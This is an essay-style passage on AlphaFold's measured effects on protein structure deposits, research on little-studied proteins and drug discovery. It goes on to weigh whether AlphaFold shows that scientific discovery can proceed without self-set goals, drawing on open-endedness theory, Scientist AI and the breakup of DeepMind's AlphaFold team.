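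Structures showing new conformations or proteins bound to biologically relevant molecules also became more common, while new folds and the first structures of whole sequence families became rarer. Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects of a good prediction. It makes experiments that would only reveal a protein's basic shape less valuable, but it makes experiments that start from that shape cheaper, for example by helping a laboratory design a version of the protein that will crystallise with a drug.

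Their result matters for AlphaFold's successors, which will train on whatever laboratories deposit. More structures of moving proteins and bound drugs would address two of AlphaFold's known weaknesses, but fewer new folds would leave the archive with few examples where a network most needs them. Laboratories have little reason to consider this when choosing their next protein, because the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model.

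Mohnen and Gans's 41% estimate is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total. The estimate comes from comparing proteins with one another, so it would be positive even if laboratories had only moved work from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

It is harder to reconcile with *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, in which Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) conclude that AlphaFold drew experimenters towards less-explored proteins. They used 245,396 PDB entries and counted a structure as novel if the archive held no earlier structure from the same group of similar sequences, with a cut-off of 70% identity. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier decline had continued. The change was concentrated among papers that cite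 AlphaFold and among proteins with confident predictions.

| | Comparison | What counts as a new target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Deposits before and after July 2021 | A protein with a less confident prediction | Almost no shift |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less AlphaFold coverage | An unsolved protein, an unsolved family or a new fold | No rise in first structures, fewer new families and folds |
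| Sun and colleagues | Share of novel structures against its earlier trend | No earlier structure in the same 70%-identity group | The decline stopped |

The studies conflict partly because they define new proteins differently. Sun and colleagues would usually count a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one as new, but Mohnen and Gans group families at 50% identity and would usually put it in a family that already has a structure. The samples also differ, because Mohnen and Gans included only curated proteins known before 2017, which leaves out some of the least familiar ones.

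Sun and colleagues assume that the share would have kept falling in a straight line, but it can't fall forever and might have levelled off even without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans have to assume that they have accounted for everything else that sets well-predicted proteins apart, such as having many known relatives. All three studies were working papers or preprints in mid-2026. The most plausible reading is that laboratories solved more proteins with moderately unfamiliar sequences, helped by molecular replacement, while entirely new folds remained rare or became rarer.

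Sun and colleagues also checked whether working faster had lowered quality. In crystallography, R-free measures how badly a finished model fits data that experimenters set aside while building it. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold 2 had worse values on average, but they also came from poorer crystals. Among structures with equally good data, the difference disappeared. AlphaFold users therefore seem to have taken on harder proteins without doing worse work.

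About a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper that cites AlphaFold 2, and the share was nearly twice as high for cryo-electron microscopy as for crystallography. Uptake rose quickly and then slowed for both methods, as it usually does with a successful laboratory tool.

### Attention to little-studied proteins

Most biologists never determine a structure, but many use structures to decide what to study. Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins to avoid comparing AlphaFold users with non-users. About 8% of Swiss-Prot proteins had an experimental structure when the database opened, so AlphaFold added little for the researchers who studied them. The rest gained a predicted structure almost immediately. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, the number of papers about the second group should have grown faster.

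They counted papers about 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that report structures. Before AlphaFold the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, papers about previously unsolved proteins increased by 16–25% relative to the others, depending on how the count treats a paper about several proteins, and by 35–40% by 2024. For one of these counts the model's coefficient was 0.201, which converts to a percentage like this:

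100 × (e^0.201 − 1) ≈ 22%

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have kept growing at the same rate without AlphaFold, which nobody can observe. Two further checks support the comparison. Papers about previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often in 2024 than papers about solved ones. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins on either side of a 15-residue limit, below which DeepMind made no predictions. Research grew faster above the limit, but the estimated relative increase for 2024 ranges from about 2 times to 200 times, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. When they counted a protein as solved if a relative with 30% sequence identity had a known structure, the main estimate fell to between 7% and 17%.

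Even a 22% relative increase for unsolved proteins leaves attention very uneven. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins had received, on average, at least nine times as many papers each as unsolved ones. If the ratio was ten, the unsolved 92% of proteins would have had about 53% of the links between papers and proteins before the increase and about 58% after it. Between 2017 and 2024, curators recorded papers of this kind for only 14% of all the proteins.

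Sun and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They used a language model to identify papers that draw on structural information and compared them with other papers that mention genes. From 2021, the structural papers were more often about genes without an experimental structure, with an estimated difference of 5.2 percentage points by 2025. Work on understudied human genes had also been declining but stabilised after 2021, and they estimate the gain at 29% relative to the 2020 level.

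These results agree better than those on experimental structures do, which makes sense. A cell biologist who wants to know what an obscure protein does can use a predicted structure straight away. A structural biologist still has to produce the protein and get it to crystallise, and AlphaFold helps only a little with that.

### From predicted structures to medicines

Medical research can use a predicted protein structure at several stages, and success at one doesn't imply success at the next. Biologists first try to establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Chemists then look for molecules that bind to it. The best candidates go through animal tests and then trials in people.

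AlphaFold's effect is easiest to see in the early stages of research. Hill and Stein found that papers linking proteins to disease shifted towards proteins with no previously solved structure, mostly from 2023. Other software can also use predicted structures as a starting model. AlphaFold is poor at predicting what a single mutation does, but Akdel and colleagues gave its predicted structures of unmutated proteins to programs designed for that task. For 33 proteins with 117,135 measured mutations, the results were at least as good as those from experimental structures. The results were worse in regions where pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, was below 50.

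The next stage is screening, in which chemists run many molecules through a docking program and test the best-ranked ones. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu, Brian Shoichet and colleagues reported a prospective test, meaning that nobody knew beforehand which molecules would bind, on two human receptors, σ2 and the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A. They screened large libraries against AlphaFold 2's models and against experimental structures, and tested hundreds of new molecules in the laboratory. The two kinds of structure gave similar success rates and similarly strong binding. A predicted structure can therefore be good enough to find molecules worth developing, although two receptors are too few to establish how often it will be.

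Hill and Stein found no significant increase by 2024 in binding experiments on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. They counted experiments in ChEMBL, a public database of how small molecules act on proteins. Their estimates were noisy, though, and companies often keep such experiments private.

Hill and Stein doubt that structural biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting with drugs, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure alone isn't enough. Before chemists invest in a protein, someone has to show that blocking it would help against a disease, and for little-studied proteins that work has only begun.

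Evidence from clinical research is indirect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no significant increase for the researchers and laboratories that used it. They counted 267 clinical articles among the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly. Clinical articles include observational studies as well as drug trials, and a citation may be only a passing mention in the introduction.

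A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market. Saquinavir, an HIV drug designed from its target's structure, took about six because regulators hurried its approval during the AIDS epidemic. A drug project that began when the AlphaFold database opened would have to move even faster to win approval by late 2026. Hill and Stein wrote in April 2026 that it was too early to expect AlphaFold to have led to new drugs on the market, or even in trials. Some patients may already be taking experimental drugs whose makers consulted an AlphaFold prediction, but this is hard to know because companies seldom publish how they chose a molecule. None of the studies described here measured a benefit to patients.

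Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021 to apply AlphaFold to drug discovery, may further shorten the early stages of drug development. Clinical trials would still take years, and Hill and Stein expect them to remain a major bottleneck even if AI speeds up all the earlier stages.

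## Whether AlphaFold shows that discovery can do without self-set goals

AlphaFold is now routinely used in protein research, although it doesn't choose which questions to study. It therefore looks like a counterexample to the strong claim that no system can make a superhuman discovery unless it sets its own goals. But the discoveries made with AlphaFold did depend on goals that people set, and how much this weakens the counterexample depends on what those goals were.

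### Who set which goal

Biochemists had wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence since Anfinsen's experiments, and DeepMind picked this problem from many it could have worked on. According to Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis had long aimed to use AI to solve problems in science, and AlphaFold was the "first proof point." In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, CASP's co-founder John Moult says one reason for the choice was that DeepMind's staff saw they could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way," to themselves as well as to the world. This was possible because CASP had been running a blind test since 1994.

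| Goal | Who set it | What the network contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Biochemists, and then DeepMind, which chose to work on it | Nothing |
| The score | CASP's organisers for the public test, DeepMind for the loss | Nothing |
| Experimental training data | The laboratories that decided which proteins to solve | Nothing |
| Extra training data | DeepMind, which chose the sequences and the confidence filter | Predicted structures and its confidence in each |
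| Proteins queried | DeepMind and EMBL-EBI for the database, users for everything else | Nothing |
| Follow-up experiments | Biologists | Predicted contacts that suggested what to alter |

During self-distillation, the network came closest to directing its own training, but even then it had no way to get more examples of the kinds of protein it predicted poorly.

AlphaFold also influenced the follow-up experiments. Deneke and colleagues altered particular amino acids in sperm proteins because the predicted structure showed the proteins touching there. The prediction gave them a more precise question, but they had already decided to study fertilisation.

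Choosing which proteins to query mattered less than one might expect. Jumper contrasts about 190,000 experimental structures with more than 200 million predicted ones. Nobody had to select those 200 million one by one, because DeepMind and EMBL-EBI ran the network on nearly every sequence in the UniProt catalogue. Skill at picking questions isn't needed if every question has the same form and can be answered in minutes.

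This approach stops working once questions involve combinations. About 20,000 human proteins can form roughly 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion groups of three, before counting drugs, DNA or proteins from other species. Most of those pairs never meet in a cell, so someone has to narrow the list. Elofsson and colleagues ran 120 pairings because they were interested in 15 particular proteins. Setting goals is therefore a much larger part of finding new complexes than of predicting single proteins.

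### The definition of open-endedness

Anyone who argues that discovery needs self-set goals has to explain what a system lacks if people always choose its questions. The most precise attempt comes from Hughes and colleagues, who define a system as open-ended if its products stay both novel and learnable to an observer.

In the formal version, a system produces a sequence of artifacts. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E is the average of that error over any randomness in the system.

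Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The novelty condition fixes the observer's knowledge at time t and requires that, however surprising artifact T is, a later one be more surprising. The learnability condition fixes the artifact and requires that more experience always reduce the observer's error.

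Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, so the papers are novel. They are also learnable, because reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. A television that keeps switching to random channels is novel but not learnable, because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

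The verdict depends on the observer. A mouse might be surprised by a series of aircraft designs but unable to learn from them, while an alien expert in aeronautics might not be surprised at all. The observer also decides which features of an artifact matter, but must choose the measure of error without knowledge of the system.

Systems can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that time horizon.

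### AlphaFold's predictions as a sequence of products

Hughes and colleagues do not apply their definition to AlphaFold, so applying it here requires choices that they did not make. Each predicted structure is treated as one artifact, and the observer is a biologist who cares only about its fold. Before each prediction, the biologist assigns a probability to every possible fold. The error is one minus the probability assigned to the fold that AlphaFold predicts.

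Suppose there are only three folds, and after many predictions the biologist gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The error is then 0.4 when the first fold comes up, 0.7 for the second and 0.9 for the third. Once the third fold has come up again, no later prediction can be more surprising to someone with that knowledge, so the novelty condition fails.

The same happens with any finite number of folds. With knowledge fixed at time t, each fold has one error, and one of the folds still to come has the largest. Nothing that follows it can exceed that error. If the proteins come up at random in the proportions the biologist expects, novelty fails even sooner, because every future prediction has the same average error:

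0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

Over a shorter period, AlphaFold could still seem open-ended. The catalogue of folds, enlarged with AlphaFold's predictions, has about 2,000 entries. A biologist who studied them in a good order, from the most common to the strangest, would find many of them surprising and instructive. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about reading Wikipedia, which can seem open-ended until the reader's memory is full.

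The argument is weaker if the observer cares about the exact position of every atom, since there is no short list of possible structures. However, DeepMind has published AlphaFold 2's weights, so anyone who runs a copy can predict its outputs, apart from small differences due to random sampling, and will never be surprised. This resembles Hughes and colleagues' argument that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset.

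AlphaGo, their example of an open-ended but narrow system, does better on this test because its artifacts are the successive players it produced during training. An observer can't use a copy of one player to predict how the next will play. But they acknowledge that none of these players would surprise an observer who already knew perfect play, so AlphaGo is also open-ended only for some observers.

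A closer parallel would treat the successive versions of AlphaFold's network during training as the artifacts. Their improvement levelled off quickly, and OpenFold gained most of its accuracy very early in training. AlphaGo's opponent improved whenever AlphaGo did, but AlphaFold trained towards a fixed set of answers.

If AlphaFold keeps surprising biologists, the novelty will therefore come mostly from what people give it. Minami and colleagues designed proteins with folds never observed in nature, and AlphaFold 2 predicted some of them correctly. In the three-fold example, a fourth fold would have an error of 1, because the biologist had assigned it zero probability. The surprise would come from the designers' decision to go beyond the folds seen in nature, although AlphaFold's ability to predict the new folds was also necessary.

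People also build new versions of the system. AlphaFold and its users together may be open-ended, as human science seems to be, even if the frozen network is not. Hughes and colleagues note that retraining on new data complicates their conclusion about models trained on fixed datasets.

An open-ended system also need not make discoveries, because the definition requires its output to be surprising and learnable but doesn't require it to be true. A network that predicted stranger and stranger structures, all wrong but in a pattern biologists could learn, would meet both conditions. Hughes and colleagues address truth separately, by requiring a superhuman system to refine its knowledge using a source of evidence.

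### Why a superhuman general system would need to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues' argument has two parts. Steps 1 to 3 concern what a superhuman system must be able to do, and steps 4 to 6 concern how anyone could build one:

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
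3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be open-ended too, or people would remain better than it at invention.
4. A system trained only on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer who has modelled the data will eventually stop being surprised.
5. It is unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect, in advance, the data from which a system could learn open-ended invention, because people rarely record in full how their ideas developed.
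6. The fastest route is therefore for the system to gather its own experience, by forming hypotheses, testing them and adding the results to what it knows.

Step 3 goes rather quickly from a claim about society to one about individuals. The first step compares the machine with any single human, but the best evidence of endless invention comes from whole societies over centuries. A single scientist works in a few fields for a few decades. A machine could outperform each scientist at every task and still depend on a society of people to keep producing new questions. The argument works better if "superhuman" means outperforming humanity as a whole.

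Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that step 5 is a forecast. They claim that collecting the dataset beforehand would be inefficient, not that such a dataset is impossible.

None of the six steps mentions self-set goals. Hughes and colleagues discuss such goals under reinforcement learning, one of four overlapping routes they sketch. The others are self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary algorithms.

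The weak claim is that a system must set its own goals to keep making discoveries without end across many fields. The argument for it needs one more premise, that a system gathering its own experience in many fields has to choose its own questions. This premise is plausible, since nobody can write a separate objective in advance for a question that nobody has thought of.

But a system can choose its own questions and still have a fixed objective. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, describe the ideal autonomous scientist as one that maximises

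E[ Σ γᵗ × I(H_t ; s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ]

Here H_t is the set of hypotheses under consideration at step t, s_t is what the system knows, and a_t is the action it takes, such as an experiment. The term I is the information that the next result is expected to give about the hypotheses. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later gains. People choose this formula once, and the system then decides which hypotheses to consider and how to test them. The weak claim is therefore compatible with people choosing the ultimate measure of success, as long as the machine chooses the questions that serve it. AlphaFold had only one level of goal, which people set.

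### What AlphaFold changes

The midnolin work is the most direct test of the strong claim. AlphaFold predicted how midnolin catches its targets, and Gu and colleagues' experiments supported the prediction. People using earlier software could not have predicted this nearly as reliably. AlphaFold, which had no self-set goals, supplied the central idea.

One defence of the strong claim is that Gu and colleagues made the discovery, because they established it. By that standard, Le Verrier would get no credit for discovering Neptune. If discovery requires both making the prediction and testing it, AlphaFold has made no discoveries and so is not a test of the strong claim.

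Another defence of the strong claim counts the biologists as part of the system, since biologists and AlphaFold together did set their own goals. This saves the claim, but it now means only that somebody has to choose a question before anyone can answer it. Few people would disagree with that, and it gives no reason to think that the machine must be the one to choose.

If a machine can deserve credit for a true and surprising prediction that other people confirm, AlphaFold counts against the strong claim that discovery needs self-set goals. Giving a machine such credit seems reasonable, although in the best cases only part of the predicted structure has been confirmed.

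In *AI delivering real-world scientific outcomes* (Shinde, 2026), Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's vice-president of research, calls protein folding a good example of superhuman intelligence because no human had been able to solve it. This is compatible with the argument of Hughes and colleagues, who work at the same company, because their conclusion concerns systems that are superhuman at a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold doesn't satisfy the first step of their argument, so its success can't refute the rest.

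AlphaFold has much less bearing on the weak claim. Its accuracy on single proteins has levelled off, as the weak claim predicts, but progress on any well-defined problem slows as it nears a complete solution. The later history is a little more informative. When little was left to solve for single proteins, AlphaFold-Multimer, AlphaFold 3 and BioEmu extended the work to complexes, drugs and moving proteins. In each case people noticed what was missing and changed the training data or the objective to address it. This shows that people can extend a line of fixed-objective systems for several rounds, but not whether a machine could take over that job or whether people could continue it in every field.

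### Whether narrow predictors would be enough for science

An admirer of AlphaFold might draw the opposite conclusion: people could choose the problems, train a narrow predictor for each, and never need a machine that sets goals. How far this would work depends on how many scientific problems resemble protein structure prediction. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) lists what makes a problem suitable for AI:

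- a massive number of possible combinations to search
- a clear measure of success to optimise
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

The list fits Go and protein structures very well. Some of the problems on which AlphaFold has struggled, or which it was never built to address, fit less well:

| Problem | Possible answers | Measure of success | Data or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
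| Playing Go | About 10^170 positions | Winning | The rules, which simulate any game exactly |
| Shape of a single protein | About 10^47 for 100 residues, in Levinthal's example | Distance from the experimental structure | About 170,000 structures when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 |
| Second shape of a fold-switching protein | Similar | Distance from the second structure | About 100 known cases, and simulations that are usually too slow |
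| Position of an unfamiliar drug | Very many | Distance from the experimental position | Few similar complexes |
| Which protein to target in a disease | About 20,000 human proteins | Whether patients improve | Few completed trials, each taking years |

The problem in the last row has by far the fewest possible answers, but it is probably the hardest for a narrow predictor to solve. Even with a perfect structure for all 20,000 proteins, researchers would have no quick way to score whether blocking one of them helps patients. This fits Hill and Stein's view that a structure alone isn't enough.

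Moult's explanation also means that AlphaFold's problem was not chosen at random. DeepMind chose protein structure because success would be easy to verify, and the problem met all of Hassabis's conditions. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that fixed objectives work on problems chosen this way, but much weaker evidence about the problems DeepMind passed over.

Data may be the hardest condition to meet. The PDB grew so large because the results fit a common format, journals required authors to deposit them, and funders paid for half a century of experiments. Few fields seem to have all of these advantages. The laboratories that filled the archive also chose which proteins to study for their own reasons, so AlphaFold's fixed objective depended on many thousands of decisions by people who set their own goals.

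People can sometimes create the missing data, as BioEmu's developers did with simulations. A narrow predictor can therefore be used on a new problem if somebody thinks the problem is worth the effort of preparing the data. This leaves the hardest part of the work to people, and it may be slow.

Human direction also helps keep research on useful questions. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring a domain as broad as all proteins might pursue useless ones, and they regard steering such a system without losing its open-endedness as an unsolved problem. AlphaFold's users avoid this difficulty because they ask only about proteins they already have a reason to study.

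### Scientist AI, a general system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative to goal-setting machines that is more general than a narrow predictor. Their system, Scientist AI, would not act as an agent. It would consist of a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

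Bengio and colleagues characterise an agent by its intelligence, meaning how well it gains knowledge and puts it to use, by its means of affecting the world, and by its pursuit of goals. They want Scientist AI to have the intelligence without motives of its own that could distort its answers. They expect it to speed up science, act as a guardrail on other AI systems that may be unsafe, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

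AlphaFold resembles this design in some ways. It uses a great deal of knowledge, takes no action in the world and pursues no goals between queries. Its record is therefore some evidence that a system can advance science without acting as an agent. But AlphaFold produces coordinates, not theories, so its success provides little evidence that the world model, the more ambitious part of the proposal, would work.

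If Scientist AI worked across many fields, it could be a counterexample to the weak claim. People would keep asking questions, and the system would keep contributing discoveries without choosing any of the questions itself. This depends on whether people could keep asking good enough questions. They might ask the system which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, for example, and then decide for themselves whether to run it. The system would then propose goals and people would decide whether to pursue them, two jobs that the term "self-set goal" combines. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well this division of labour would work.

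### AlphaFold as a tool for agents

Wei and colleagues divide the use of AI in science into four levels by autonomy:

1. At the lowest level, a "computational oracle" solves one well-defined problem. A scientist chooses the type of model, the data and the loss, and the trained model returns an output for each new input and does nothing further.
2. An automated assistant carries out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has given it, such as running a standard analysis.
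3. An autonomous partner forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and revises its ideas, while people set the broad direction.
4. A "generative architect," which does not yet exist, would invent new scientific methods and concepts.

The first description fits AlphaFold closely. Wei and colleagues suggest the "Nobel-Turing Test," in which an AI system makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, as a possible benchmark for the fourth level. AlphaFold helped its makers win a Nobel Prize though it is only a first-level system. The levels therefore measure how much of the work a system does without people, and are a poor guide to the importance of its results.

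Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) name AlphaFold in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* as a landmark system that solves a scientific subtask. They argue that such tools remain isolated because a scientist still has to frame the problem, prepare the inputs, notice failures and decide what each result means for the next step. They think the bottleneck is often this coordination rather than the accuracy of the models. In their own system, SCION, a group of language-model agents does much of the coordination and calls specialised tools as needed.

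If they are right, AlphaFold's successors will mostly serve as instruments that agents use. This would fit the weak claim quite well, because discovery would depend on something above the predictor that decides what to predict. But Zheng and colleagues leave the most important goals to people, who would still pose the main questions, define the search space and set ethical limits. SCION's agents choose only the intermediate steps. Zheng and colleagues report that SCION outperformed earlier research agents on tasks such as designing molecules and screening antibodies, but these are its developers' own tests, and they don't measure whether agents can choose worthwhile questions.

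### The end of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the company had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' authors to other work over the previous year. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time authors had left the company. Jumper had announced in June that he was joining the rival company Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were to follow him.

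Kohli told the Financial Times that DeepMind had organised its research for nine years around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved." The Decoder reports that the company is now also building systems based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research. Deccan Chronicle's *Modern AI Tools Cutting Research Time, Says Google DeepMind Official* reports that Kohli had already described "AI Co-Scientist" systems, which generate and refine hypotheses, at a conference in February. He said one had taken days to produce findings that took researchers nearly ten years.

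The Next Web describes the company's turn from dedicated teams working on one hard problem towards a race to build an "AI scientist." One could take this as a sign that the people who built the most successful narrow predictor have concluded that general systems will discover more than systems with fixed objectives. But a company's strategy shows what its managers expect, and they may be wrong.

The researchers interviewed by Scientific American have a simpler explanation for the team's end. Debora Marks of Harvard, whose group's earlier work on protein prediction helped lead to AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult agreed that DeepMind had met the goal it set itself, and doubted that the team's end would slow the field, because outside groups were already continuing the work. This is what one would expect of a fixed objective, because once a system has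 met it, somebody has to choose the next one, and AlphaFold had no way of doing that.

Money and competition may also have played a part. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Jumper and Adler had moved to a group working on AI coding, where Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A week after the Financial Times report, Fortune (2026) described a wider reorganisation in which Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. If commercial pressure explains most of the change, the team's end has little to do with how discoveries are made.

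Google DeepMind is also still pursuing narrower scientific projects. Some of the AlphaFold researchers moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. In Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*, a company spokesperson says many of them are still working on scientific and technological advances within Google and its sister companies. DeepMind seems to have added general research systems to its specialised ones.

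Those general systems could eventually provide better evidence about the weak claim than AlphaFold can, but only if their developers record who chose each question as well as who answered it. A system that answers a question in days still relies on human goals if people spent years working out what to ask.
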